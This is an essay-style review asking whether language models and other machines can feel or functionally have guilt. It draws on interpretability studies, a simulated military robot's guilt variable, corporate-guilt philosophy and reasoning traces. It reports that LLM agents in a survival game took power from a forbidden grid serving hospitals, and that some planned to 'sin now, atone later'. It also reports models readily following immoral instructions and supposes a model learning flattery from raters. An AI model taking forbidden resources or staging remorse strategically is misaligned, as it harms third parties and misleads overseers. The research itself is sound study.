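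To test the link between concept and variety, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of rounds from the same conversation. The change in the concept, measured in the hidden states, predicted with about 83 percent accuracy whether the model's uncertainty would fall. They also inserted immoral instructions into the second, fifth and eighth rounds. The hidden states immediately became much more toxic, even though every earlier instruction had been moral.

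This obedience seems to count against the comparison with guilt, because a person who has internalized a standard should resist an order to break it. But it is weak evidence about models that developers have trained at length to be harmless, because the models tested lacked the kind of training most likely to make a model internalize a moral standard. Liu and colleagues chose Mistral for their 2024 experiments partly because it had no safety training, and the 2025 experiments on toxicity used a descendant of Mistral that developers had trained to follow instructions.

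### Correction prompts as steering

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for the procedural view. It tested six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks. In two tasks, the models were told to revise their continuation of a sentence to be less or more toxic. In the other two, they were told to revise a character's action in a short story so that it observed or violated a social norm. For each result, automatic classifiers scored 500 items from 0 to 1. The table gives the range across the six models after one revision. The shorter instructions leave out a second sentence that spelled out the demand.

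| Instruction | Score | Change with full instruction | Change with shorter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it non-toxic | Toxicity | −0.13 to −0.41 | −0.11 to −0.36 |
| Make it toxic | Toxicity | +0.58 to +0.85 | +0.07 to +0.21 |
| Observe the norm | Morality | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.09 to +0.13 |
| Violate the norm | Morality | −0.79 to −0.90 | −0.72 to −0.87 |

The self-critique loop that improves the morality of a model's answers can also worsen it, and by a wider margin. This is partly because the models' first answers already scored between 0.85 and 0.92 for morality, which left little room to improve.

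Lee and colleagues then compared these revisions with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its hidden states as it runs. To make a steering vector that points from toxic towards non-toxic, they averaged the hidden states for thousands of non-toxic texts and subtracted the average for toxic ones. For each correction prompt, they did a similar subtraction with the model's revised and original answers. The resulting difference pointed in a similar direction to the steering vector, and matched it much more closely than random directions or the difference produced by a request to be more concise. This held even with steering vectors made from a different collection of texts.

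Some of that similarity is expected, because the revised answers are politer than the originals, and their hidden states would probably differ in roughly this way however the model had arrived at them. In a more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues added the average shift to a model's hidden states while it gave its first answer to a new prompt, with no correction prompt. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the full correction prompt did. The comparison favors the method, because they plotted the best result from all the layers and strengths they had tried. Even so, the improvement that people attribute to self-critique can occur without a draft or a critique.

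Even so, recognising a fault may still play a part when a model does criticise its draft. A tap on the knee can make a person's leg kick, but people also kick on purpose.

### Does the prompt reveal a standard the model already has?

Defenders of the comparison with guilt have a good reply to much of this. They argue that the prompt activates a standard the model acquired in training. A parent who tells a teenager to "be nice" to a grieving aunt similarly relies on the teenager knowing, from years of earlier lessons, what that involves. Ganguli and colleagues never defined bias for their models or told them how the test would score it, and say they relied entirely on concepts the model had already learned. A request to check the tone of an email doesn't mention condolences, either.

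However, the models have learned how to be immoral just as well. Lee and colleagues' request to violate a social norm also relied on concepts the models had already learned, and it worked extremely well. A correction prompt can show that a model has learned a standard, but guilt, on Malti's account, also requires making that standard one's own. One could test whether a model has done this by looking at what it does when nobody mentions the standard, and at how hard it is to persuade the model to abandon it.

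There is a little evidence on both points. The six models mostly observed the norm in their first answers to the story task, before being asked for a correction. They also needed less encouragement to become polite than to become toxic. The shorter request for non-toxic text worked nearly as well as the full one, whereas the shorter request for toxic text had a fairly small effect. This might reflect an acquired preference for civility. But it may also reflect the wording of the full request for toxic text, which asked for hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, all of which a toxicity classifier easily detects. And the shorter request to violate a norm worked nearly as well as the full one. Any preference for civility was therefore narrow, and adding one sentence to the request was enough to overcome it. The models' first drafts are better evidence of any standards they had acquired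 than their corrections are.

Hidden states can help settle part of this dispute by showing that a model distinguishes toxic text from polite text. Adding a vector to them can show that this distinction affects what the model writes. However, the measures in these experiments don't distinguish the model's own faults from other people's. Liu and colleagues derived their toxicity measure from a collection of labelled comments, so it should respond to a stranger's insult as readily as to one the model wrote. It also can't distinguish a model that disapproves of its draft from one that is following an order to be polite. Other researchers have run a more direct test by looking for internal features related to guilt.

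### Machines with a guilt variable

Engineers have programmed guilt into a few systems, so the cause of the behaviour is known. The roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam presented one such system for military robots in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the design in more detail in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012). They tested it only in simulation.

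The robot's guilt is a single number. It goes up when human operators criticise the robot's conduct. It also goes up after the robot has fired a weapon if the harm to civilians or friendly forces, or the damage to civilian buildings, turns out to be significantly worse than the robot had estimated. The amount added is:

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the situation's power to cause guilt, and *θ* is the robot's threshold for guilt. *β* combines friendly casualties, civilian casualties, any civilian casualties or damage beyond what the target's importance allowed, and the operators' input. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and can be lower when the mission is more important. For instance, if *β* is 10 and *θ* is 2, the same harm adds 4 units of guilt on a routine mission with *a* at 0.5 and 0.8 units on a vital one with *a* at 0.1. The designers chose the weights for the different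 kinds of harm arbitrarily.

During a mission, the robot's guilt value can only rise, unless an operator overrides it. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated mission, an uncrewed helicopter carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun, each with its own guilt limit. Once guilt reaches the maximum, the robot cannot fire anything until people have reviewed the mission, although it can still do reconnaissance.

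This robot has some of the marks of guilt that the airline's model lacks. Its misdeeds change its conduct for the rest of the mission, and other people's criticism is added to its guilt value. But unlike the three-year-olds who calmed down after mending what they had broken, the robot makes no repairs, and nothing it does can lower that value. Arkin and colleagues say that "guilt" refers to the variable and that the robot does not feel guilty as a human might. Anyone who holds that guilt must be felt will therefore conclude that the robot has none. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to remorse and compassion in robots that look after children or elderly people.

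In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave language models a similar variable, and their agents did try to make amends. Each simulation put four copies of the same model in a 13-turn survival game. Every agent used one unit of power per turn. It could draw more from a small shared battery or take ten units from a forbidden grid, which, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. Agents could also talk or give power to each other.

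Mohammadi and Yavari added the guilt signal to two of the worst offenders among the 11 models they had tested. When an agent took power from the forbidden grid, a variable labelled "cortisol" rose by 10, then fell by 1 each turn. While it was high, the program added a first-person message to the agent's input describing strong guilt and "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second variable produced a message of satisfaction after cooperation. The table shows how often the four agents used the grid per game, averaged over ten games. The last row covers games without these variables, in which Mohammadi and Yavari instead told the agents in the starting prompt that using the grid would make them feel guilty and that sharing power would feel good.

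| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce power | Gemini 2.0 Flash, ample power | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce power | Qwen 2.5 72B, ample power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 36.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| Feelings described in advance | 8.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |

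The guilt message had a large effect. Agents that received it apologised, invited the others to talks and tried to give power away. One wrote that it felt "immense guilt for tapping the forbidden grid" and wanted to compensate for the harm. Mohammadi and Yavari stress that nobody had instructed the agents to make amends. But the message, written in the first person, said that they felt guilty and wanted to rectify their mistake, which is close to an instruction.

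The agents also wrongly offered their compensation to one another, including to agents that had used the grid themselves, instead of to the humans whose hospitals and homes had lost power. The game gave them no way to return power to the grid, but they could still refrain from using it again, and they mostly did.

Mohammadi and Yavari argue that their system is far more effective than describing the feelings in the prompt. Their figures support this for Qwen when power was scarce, but the two methods did about equally well for Gemini under scarcity. When power was ample, the prompt did better for both models. Adding a written memory of each offence improved the guilt system. For example, it cut Qwen's offences under scarcity from 6.9 to 3.9.

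The plain prompt also led to a pattern that Mohammadi and Yavari call "sin now, atone later", in which an agent planned to take power from the grid and then ease its guilt by giving some to another agent. Agents with the plain prompt gave power away more often than agents with the guilt and satisfaction signals, for both models and at every level of scarcity. When power was ample, the four Qwen agents averaged 19.4 transfers per game with the plain prompt and 1.0 with the signals. Measuring guilt by counting acts of restitution would therefore give the highest scores to agents that had often planned the restitution before doing anything wrong.

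An apology followed by a gift can come from remorse, but it can also come from a sentence that a program inserts or from a plan to offend and make up for it afterwards. An observer without access to the program might not be able to tell which. In this experiment, the program also tracked who had done wrong, since it raised "cortisol" only in the agent that had used the grid. The three-year-olds with the block tower had no such help, so a comparable test for a language model would have to let the model recognize for itself whose fault the damage was.

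## Guilt as a function and guilt as a feeling

In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. United first tried to blame him, then issued an apology that one public relations specialist called "back-against-the-wall, through-gritted-teeth". Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, find the outrage over United's denial more striking than the wrong itself. People evidently wanted the airline to be sorry, though it isn't obvious that an airline can be sorry.

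Philosophers have developed the idea of guilt without feeling mainly by discussing companies. A company can admit fault, pay compensation and change its rules, but most philosophers in this debate doubt that it feels anything when it does. A language model that revises an unkind email raises much the same problem. On the functional view, anything that plays the same role as guilt counts as guilt, or as close enough to it for moral purposes, while on the feeling view guilt must include a painful feeling.

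### The guilt of a chemical company

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, defend the functional view in detail. They conclude that if a company can have its own beliefs, desires and intentions, it can also have states similar enough to guilt and indignation for full moral agency. They call such a state a "moral equivalent" of guilt and leave open whether it is guilt in the strict sense.

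The argument begins with the idea, familiar from Strawson, that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt, because guilt is how people normally meet the demand an indignant person makes.

Björnsson and Hess's next premise is that beliefs and desires matter for rational action because of what they do, and that something in a company can do the same. They imagine Acme, a fairly small maker of industrial chemicals that aims to be both profitable and environmentally responsible. When its board members vote, they reason from Acme's commitments rather than their own. A board of environmentalists might therefore vote to weaken the environmental policy, because profit is more central to the company. The staff then carry out the new policy whether or not they agree with it. The policy guides Acme's actions much as an intention guides a person's, although it may match nobody's private wishes.

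Björnsson and Hess then list what goes with guilt in people:

- a belief that one is to blame for something bad, because it came from ill will or a lack of proper regard
- attention to that responsibility
- sadness and regret, perhaps mixed with anger at oneself
- a readiness to blame oneself, put up with harsh treatment, and bear the cost of compensation or penance
- a readiness to change one's ways
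- a sense that these reactions are appropriate, and a motive for them that is at least partly direct and not calculated

A company can pay compensation and express regret, but two effects that guilt has on people are harder to reproduce. Guilt moves people to make amends without first weighing punishment or reputation, and it keeps their attention on the wrong when other matters compete for it. A company that lacked both effects would make amends only when that was good for business.

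The last step is to show how ordinary procedures could do these two jobs. In the example, a competitor, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river, causing a public outcry. A quick investigation suggests that the accusation may be true, so the board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers behind the new production line, hires a consultant, donates to environmental causes and begins an expensive assessment of the damage. Many employees become more careful without anyone telling them to, and in time this becomes normal at Acme. Promotions, penalties and policies keep attention on the harm, as they usually keep it on profit. Acme compensates the victims because its standing position is that those who cause harm should do so. All of this could happen even if nobody at Acme felt guilty or believed that the company had done anything wrong.

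Björnsson and Hess accept that a responsible agent may need some of what consciousness does for people, such as making information available to every system that controls action. Reports and meetings can do that in a company. If procedures also supply the motive and the attention, Björnsson and Hess see nothing left for the feeling of guilt to do, and they challenge sceptics to name something.

Acme investigated only after a rival had denounced it in public, so the example doesn't show what Acme would have done if nobody had noticed, which was Freud's test for a real conscience. Some of the donations are also "highly publicized". Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's habit of making amends may also have begun as concern for reputation, and that what counts is what triggers the response now. That seems right, but it makes the claim hard to check for any real company, because an outsider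 would need to know what the company does when silence would serve it better than an apology.

### What an injured person wants

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, people in New Orleans were furious with BP but had trouble finding a target for their anger. Some boycotted BP's petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott hurt independent owners. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019), Shoemaker, who lived in the city at the time, sees a paradox here, since companies do blameworthy things and yet angry blame doesn't seem to reach them.

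Shoemaker accepts much of the functional view. He grants that a company could have an equivalent of guilt, if guilt is a drive to apologise and repair, and an equivalent of regret, which leads to a change of policy. But he does not think it could have an equivalent of remorse.

Shoemaker tries to identify the aim of angry blame by looking at what makes people give it up. Suppose a friend promised to help you move house and never came. He might admit he was wrong, apologise, or offer to make it up to you, and each of these helps. But sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness in the psychological research Shoemaker cites. If you found out that your friend had faked his remorse, you would probably take your forgiveness back, because the apology mattered to you as a sign of remorse.

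Shoemaker defines remorse as "the painful acknowledgment of what I did to you from your perspective", and he doesn't mind if others count it as part of guilt. Suppose a friend lets you down and feels no pain at the time. It hurts him later, when he goes over what happened and sees it as you saw it. On the functional view, this feeling motivates and informs the wrongdoer, so something else that did both could replace it. For Shoemaker, the injured person is asking for the feeling itself.

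Björnsson offers Shoemaker a counterexample in which BP writes to everyone it harmed, brings in independent experts, admits that it thought too little about safety, and meets regularly to consider what it should have done differently. None of this is a ploy. It is hard to see what more an angry person could reasonably ask for. Shoemaker replies that these are all decisions and actions, which between people are only signs of what blame demands. If he began to wonder whether BP was sincere, he says, there would be nothing more to find out, because BP has no emotions for the apology to express.

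Morrison and colleagues answer that we can't look inside other people either, so we rely on credible signals from them too. This only partly answers Shoemaker, who denies that there is any fact about whether BP felt remorse. There is such a fact about your friend, even if you never learn it. But Shoemaker goes too far in saying that there would be nothing to find out. BP's internal emails might reveal that its executives planned the meetings to calm the press, or that they went ahead against their lawyers' advice to stay silent. Such emails couldn't show that BP felt anything, but they would be good evidence about whether it meant what it wrote.

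Shoemaker responds to the paradox by separating kinds of responsibility. An agent is answerable if it can weigh reasons, explain its decisions and revise them. It is accountable if it can also take in how its conduct looks and feels to someone else. He thinks companies are answerable but not accountable, so people can sensibly protest against BP but not be angry with it in the way they would be with the friend.

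Shoemaker ends by conceding that blame may demand sincerity, and that remorse may be only the human way of showing it. A company might then become at least somewhat accountable by installing a commitment device, a costly response that starts automatically whenever the company does wrong, regardless of the effect on its short-term profits. Shoemaker thinks companies would have to do much more than they do now. Arkin's simulated robot, which loses the use of its weapons as its guilt value rises, comes rather close to the device he describes.

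### Seven executives and a prisoner of war

*Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes* (LeBar, 2019) examines an apology that worked. Mitsubishi forced James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, to work in one of its copper mines in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had heat for two hours a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 Japan's ambassador offered a general apology to the war's many victims, and Murphy was among the former prisoners who turned their backs and left. Six years later, seven Mitsubishi executives met him privately in Los Angeles. They apologised for specific acts, such as withholding food and medical treatment. One spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being", and all seven bowed. Murphy said afterwards that he hadn't expected so much feeling.

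LeBar objects that the functional view considers only what guilt does for the wrongdoer. In this case the emotion mattered to Murphy, and LeBar finds it hard to imagine what a company could have put in its place. He admits that this doesn't prove there is no substitute. He also notes that Acme becomes indignant only about an attack on itself, whereas people are indignant about cruelty to strangers.

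But the two apologies to Murphy differed in more than feeling. The first came from a government and was meant for almost everyone, while the second came from the company that had wronged him and concerned what it had done. Murphy might have accepted a dry but specific apology from Mitsubishi. If the executives had been excellent actors, he would have been just as satisfied. The case is good evidence that victims want wrongdoers to feel something, but weaker evidence that guilt requires feeling.

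LeBar still wants to count companies as members of the moral community. Following the philosopher Peter French, he suggests that a company's rules can authorise certain people to feel on its behalf, so that the executives' remorse counts as Mitsubishi's. On this account, a functional state is not enough, because some living person has to have the emotion.

Mitsubishi was responsible but felt nothing. The seven executives had joined the company long after the war, so they weren't responsible for what it had done. Yang argues in *How Is Vicarious Feeling Possible?* that guilt is by its nature tied to personal responsibility. If so, whatever the executives felt wasn't guilt.

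### Guilt as recognising a claim

Stephen Darwall's moral philosophy helps explain why it mattered whom Mitsubishi apologised to. Suppose the airline had sent the curt reply, and the widow had written back that it was heartless. In Darwall's view, she is making a claim that she has the standing to make, and this gives the airline a new reason to act, one that comes from her. If the airline changed only because heartless emails lose customers, or because heartlessness is bad no matter who points it out, it would not be responding to her claim. Someone who feels guilty accepts such a claim and makes the same demand of himself.

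Darwall calls the ability to recognise and answer these claims second-personal competence. Morrison and colleagues try to give it a functional definition that could fit a company. They propose three conditions:

- Other people can meaningfully resent the company itself, and not just the individuals who work there.
- People can start a dialogue with the company by expressing their resentment. This takes a forum that is open to everyone and a procedure that carries complaints to those who make decisions. Hiring someone to read angry posts is not enough if they go no further.
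- The company can treat other people as sources of moral reasons, look at its own conduct from their side, and then either justify itself or admit fault, make amends and change.

The third condition excludes some organisations that reason quite well. Morrison and colleagues imagine ImpactCo, a charity whose schools greatly improve children's prospects. It discovers that a staff member has sexually abused pupils, weighs justice for them against the damage a scandal would do to its mission, and covers up the crime. ImpactCo can deliberate and act on its conclusions. But its culture lets it consider the children only as a factor in its future work, so it can't recognise that they have a claim on it.

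On this definition, a company only has to be able to conclude that guilt would be appropriate if it were a human being; it doesn't have to feel guilty. Morrison and colleagues don't say that any real company meets the conditions. They say a company can look at itself from someone else's point of view because its members can do this and the company combines their judgements.

On their account, a psychopath can discuss the wrong he did and still lack second-personal competence, because other people's claims don't move him. Language models are very good at discussing what they did, so a gracious answer to the widow's complaint would reveal little about whether the model was responding to her claim or to an instruction to placate unhappy customers.

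### Deserving the pain

Some philosophers have a more direct reason to insist on feeling. Andreas Carlsson and Randolph Clarke hold that to be blameworthy is to deserve the pain of guilt. Suppose the clerk sends the widow a cruel email, apologises perfectly and never does it again, but is cheerful throughout. Many people would think she had got off too lightly, even though she had done everything practical that anyone could ask. If wrongdoers deserve the pain itself, then something that cannot feel pain cannot be blameworthy in this sense, however well it behaves afterwards.

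Morrison and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Amy Sepinwall a version of the claim that guilt has to hurt in order to work. On her account, we blame people to make them feel guilty because the discomfort leads them to change. A functionalist can reply that anything else that produced the change would do as well. But that reply doesn't answer someone who holds the stronger view that the pain is fitting whether or not it improves anybody.

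Björnsson and Hess reply to this view too. They deny that pain is strictly necessary, since an agent with the right motives and attention is already a suitable object of indignation. They suggest that indignant people want the wrongdoer to be in pain because pain is disruptive and unwelcome. Acme's state is also disruptive and unwelcome. Once Acme commits itself to protecting the river, that commitment clashes with plans and habits that rest on its old priorities, and Acme is motivated to resolve the clash.

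This is probably the best answer open to a functionalist, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The people who suffer from turmoil at Acme are its employees, many of whom did nothing wrong. Sceptics can also draw on *Zombies Incorporated*, which argues that companies resemble the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but have no experiences. On this view, companies only mimic human-like agents. The paper still favours praising and blaming companies to a limited extent, because that serves human interests. Optimists justify blame in the same way, and Strawson found that justification inadequate.

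A critique-and-revise loop seems to lack even Acme's substitute for pain. The model has no stake in the curt draft, so nothing in the model resists replacing that draft with the kinder one.

### What a model would need beyond the loop

Several philosophers have questioned whether machines need feelings to have a place in moral life. *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024) rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they lack the capacity for feelings, but doesn't claim to prove that machines can have emotions. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that an agent could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. *Robots and reactive attitudes* (Antill, 2024) argues that sophisticated but non-conscious AI could be a fitting object of attitudes such as love.

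If these arguments succeed, they remove one obstacle to guilt in machines, but a model would still need something that does guilt's work. Björnsson and Hess's list and Darwall's idea of a claim suggest what that would involve for the airline's model:

- It would react differently to the same curt email depending on whether it or a trainee had written it, and the reaction would lapse if it learned that it wasn't to blame. When a fuller investigation clears Acme in the original story, Acme takes back its apologies.
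- It would distinguish a lack of regard from a slip. Getting the booking reference wrong and ignoring a death are both faults in a draft, but only the second suggests indifference to the widow.
- It would correct the email because of what the email does to her, and would do so even when no score or reviewer rewarded the correction.
- The wrong would keep its hold on the model's attention while other work competed for it, for instance when the model had 200 more emails to answer.
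- It would try to put things right for the person it had harmed, and would accept some cost in doing so.
- The episode would affect how it treated the next bereaved customer.

The loop in the original example clearly shows little of this beyond fixing the draft. Researchers can test most of the other requirements by changing who wrote a draft, who is watching, or what the model loses by correcting it. Some researchers look for the relevant state inside the model.

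On the functional view, the fact that developers trained language models with rewards is a weaker objection to their having guilt than it seems. This training might suggest that all their self-correction is strategic, but Björnsson and Hess point out that human guilt may also have a strategic explanation in evolution or upbringing, and that this doesn't make a particular person's guilt a calculation. Similarly, a model that learned to correct itself because corrections earned rewards could now be doing so for another reason. The test is whether it still corrects itself when there is clearly no reward.

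The second is that a model's fixed weights carry no lesson from one customer to the next. But part of Acme's lesson is also stored outside anyone's brain, in written policies that employees consult. If Acme counts as having learned, then a model that writes itself a note about bereaved customers and follows it the next day may have learned in the same sense. The guilt would then belong to the whole system of model, notes and program, not to the weights. It would matter who decided to write the note, because a supervisor who adds one to the model's input has changed its instructions, much as he might correct a form letter.

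On the feeling view, a model could meet every requirement on the list and still have no guilt. Under Shoemaker's distinction, the widow could ask the model for an explanation and demand a better reply, since a model that can weigh reasons and revise its decisions may be answerable. She could not sensibly demand remorse, and written remorse would not be much comfort to her. Both Shoemaker and LeBar draw on the economist Robert Frank's idea that emotions make people trustworthy partners by committing them to conduct that requires sacrifice. Shoemaker adds that sincere remorse is hard to fake. A language model can easily produce a paragraph of remorse, and could do so just as readily for a character in a novel.

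### Companies have people in them

The comparison with companies has a serious gap, because a company consists largely of people who can feel guilt, and a language model contains no people. Defenders of corporate guilt rely on those people more than their conclusions suggest. In Björnsson and Hess's example, Acme hires staff with "an especially good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt", who presumably acquired it partly by feeling guilty. Morrison and colleagues derive a company's second-personal competence from its members' competence. LeBar requires human beings to carry the company's remorse.

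A functionalist can reply that the people at Acme contribute their work, not their feelings. In the central version of the example, nobody feels guilty about the river, but Björnsson and Hess hold that Acme's state is still the moral equivalent of guilt. They allow that it would be deeper if the staff shared it. If they are right, the staff need not feel guilty during the episode, and the analogy still holds.

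The disagreement is clearer if we imagine Acme replacing its employees one at a time with language models that do the same jobs equally well. For Björnsson and Hess, nothing morally important about Acme's guilt should change, provided that the models notice the same harms and keep the same commitments. On LeBar's account, Acme loses its capacity for remorse when the last person leaves. Noticing the same harms is a demanding condition, though, because an employee who has hurt somebody and regretted it knows what to look for in a complaint, and a model might not look for the same things.

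In one respect a language model is a better candidate for guilt than a company, because a single model can write the email, find fault with it and revise it. Acme's guilt is spread over a board, a consultant and a policy manual, and the anger at BP had no clear target partly because a company is so scattered. LeBar considers a related case in a footnote on Data, the robot in *Star Trek*, whose apparent empathy runs on silicon. He allows that such a machine is conceivable and that it might change how people and machines regard each other, but in 2019 he thought nobody understood the idea well enough to use it.

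The closest thing a model has to Acme's staff is the text it was trained on, in which many people describe feeling guilty and tell others why they should feel guilty too. That text may have given the model some of the practical understanding that Acme gets by hiring people, but it can't do what the executives did for Murphy. If the curt reply had reached the widow and she wanted someone to be sorry, the airline could still ask an employee to call her.

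## The view that self-criticism is other people's criticism taken in

The clerk who winces at her curt email learned from other people the standard she fell short of. Some philosophers care less about whether the wince hurts than about where self-criticism comes from and what keeps it going. That approach suits language models, which learned about kindness mostly from people's writing.

### McGeer on what blame does

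McGeer argues that blame and forgiveness help to build the ability they presuppose. She is responding to a puzzle about Strawson's method. Strawson thought philosophers could learn what makes someone a responsible agent by studying how people blame and forgive each other, but it isn't obvious why that should work. McGeer considers two answers and finds both unsatisfactory. Responsibility might be set by current norms, as fashion is, or it might be like the colour red, which objects have whether or not anyone looks at them.

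McGeer thinks of that ability, recognising and responding to moral reasons, as a skill. People have it to different degrees, and it can improve or decay. It depends partly on what a person is like inside, but very largely on feedback. Moral reasons mostly concern how people should treat each other, and people work that out together and keep revising it, so the feedback has to come from other people and never quite stops.

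Suppose the clerk sends the curt reply and the widow writes back angrily. On McGeer's account, the widow is not only judging the clerk but also asking her to justify herself or, failing that, to admit that she missed something important, be sorry and do better. If the clerk responds with guilt, she shows the widow that she has understood. If the widow then forgives her, the clerk becomes more confident that she can notice such things in future. The clerk might instead reply indignantly that the airline forbids personal remarks. They would then have a real disagreement about what she owed a grieving customer, and at least one of them may learn from it.

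McGeer therefore requires little of a responsible agent. The clerk can be responsible even if she couldn't see the reason for kindness when she wrote the email. She only needs to be susceptible to other people's reactions, "experienced as a form of moral address", so that they can bring her to see such reasons. McGeer expects ordinary human emotions to play a large part in this, but leaves the psychology to later work. If she is right about the emotions, it will be hard to extend her view to a language model.

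### Internalization by degrees

In *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2024), Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd illustrate how the process starts with a boy called Thomas, who pulls a classmate's hair. The teacher glares at him and asks how he would feel if his classmate did it to him. In time he knows what reaction to expect even when nobody is watching. They call this internalization, but add that adults still need real audiences. On the view they describe, even the most virtuous people must stay sensitive to what others think of their conduct.

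This makes internalization a matter of degree. A clerk might write kind emails for months with nobody checking, then slowly become brisker in an office where nobody minds. She seems to have taken the standard in, at least partly. We can judge the degree by asking how long she can keep to it without support, how much support she needs, and how far her kindness extends beyond the cases people have corrected her on.

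In *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Holroyd defends a version of McGeer's view and compares people's sensitivity to reasons to the immune system, which can fight diseases it already recognises and learn to recognise new ones. People likewise become sensitive to new reasons partly through the audience they have or expect to have. Holroyd points out that it is unclear who belongs to this audience. If it includes only people the clerk will realistically face, she has little chance to improve in an uncritical office. But she could get criticism her colleagues don't provide if the audience also includes people she merely imagines, such as a group of bereaved customers reading her emails aloud.

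The people whose criticism we take in can also do harm. Jefferson and colleagues compare street gangs with online communities of incels, men who bond over their lack of sexual relationships and often express hatred of women. Both groups dull their members' concern for outsiders, and gangs do this more because they take over more of a member's life. A gang member could presumably feel bad about having shown mercy. So even if a model's self-criticism is other people's criticism taken in, it isn't necessarily good criticism. If the people rating a model's answers preferred flattery, the model might learn to find fault with its honest drafts.

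A language model's weights are fixed, so any standard in them does not decay, even if nobody corrects the model for a year. People are worse at keeping their standards without correction. But McGeer would probably not count this as an advantage for the model, because people keep revising what they owe each other, and the model's weights would not reflect those revisions.

### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

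After the widow's complaint, the clerk might check every email for coldness only because she dreads another angry letter. Her emails would be kinder, but she would have learned to avoid blame without learning to care about widows. Gogoshin (2023), in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, argues that McGeer doesn't avoid this problem. McGeer makes responsibility depend on sensitivity to moral reasons but then, in Gogoshin's view, redefines that sensitivity to fit what blame can achieve. Gogoshin's dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, calls the missing ability moral autonomy. A morally autonomous person responds directly to what makes an action right, whatever others think of it, and will sometimes have to do the right thing even when others blame her for it.

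Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, explains why blame falls short with the example of a man who promised to help a friend move but stayed at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, and it gives the man new reasons to apologise and to keep his promises. But breaking the promise was wrong before the friend resented it, and would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out why the man didn't come. Gogoshin concludes that resentment can accompany a moral reason but isn't itself that reason, so it directly shapes only behaviour.

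If Gogoshin is right, internalized guilt is harder to identify than Freud and Hoffman thought. They treated good conduct without an enforcer as the sign of a real conscience, but conditioned behaviour also persists after the rewards and punishments stop. A person who behaves well when nobody is watching may therefore be acting from a well-established habit rather than for a moral reason.

The best reply on McGeer's behalf is that blame usually has content. An electric shock only hurts, but the clerk learns from the widow's letter that a woman wrote about her husband's death and the airline ignored it. This is the reason she had overlooked. She can also dispute the letter, which would be pointless if she only wanted the anger to stop. Gogoshin concedes that people must be sensitive to others' reactions to respond to the full range of moral considerations, and that children with good habits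 can later learn to respond to reasons.

I think this reply shows that people can learn moral reasons from being blamed, but not that a particular person has learned them that way, and kinder emails can't settle that either.

The same doubt applies to a model that developers have trained on scores.

### From talking to others to talking to oneself

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, thought that reflection itself begins between people. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he argued that thought and language are separate at first and become connected as a child develops. Children first learn to speak with others, and in the preschool years they also talk aloud to themselves as they play or work. Vygotsky believed that this private speech later becomes silent inner speech.

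He noticed that children talked to themselves when they were trying to understand a situation, solve a problem or plan what to do. Schoolchildren with a similar problem fell silent for a while and then solved it. When he asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what preschoolers said aloud. Private speech also fell sharply when he placed children among others who could not understand them, so even talk that served only the child seemed to depend on a sense that somebody might be listening.

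Speech changes as it becomes internal. Vygotsky described inner speech as largely "thinking in pure meanings", with few of the words a listener would need. The clerk may think only "her husband" before she reaches for the delete key.

A reasoning trace is more like a preschooler's private speech. It is fully worded and helps with the task. Some models also comment less with practice, as Qwen did when it stopped remarking on its failed attempts at Countdown. But a child first takes part in conversations and later plays both roles alone, whereas a model learns during pre-training to predict both sides of a vast number of conversations it had no part in, so it can learn how people scold and apologise before anyone has scolded it.

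### Disagreeing voices in reasoning traces

If self-criticism is a conversation taken inward, it might still show features of conversation. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for such features in the working text of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to these models and to ordinary assistants built from the same base models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether each output contained them, and its judgements agreed fairly well with a human rater's.

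The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often these features appeared in the reasoning models' traces, after controlling for the problem and trace length. Negative reactions include disagreement, antagonism and tension.

| Feature of the trace | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question and answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifts to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciles conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |
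| Contains negative reactions | +16.2 | +45.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 did most of this more often on harder problems, much as Vygotsky's preschoolers talked to themselves when they had something to work out.

One task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge identified seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's trace. One of these proposed stylish alternatives, and another, which was disagreeable, objected that a proposal "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". The ordinary assistant's trace had only one perspective.

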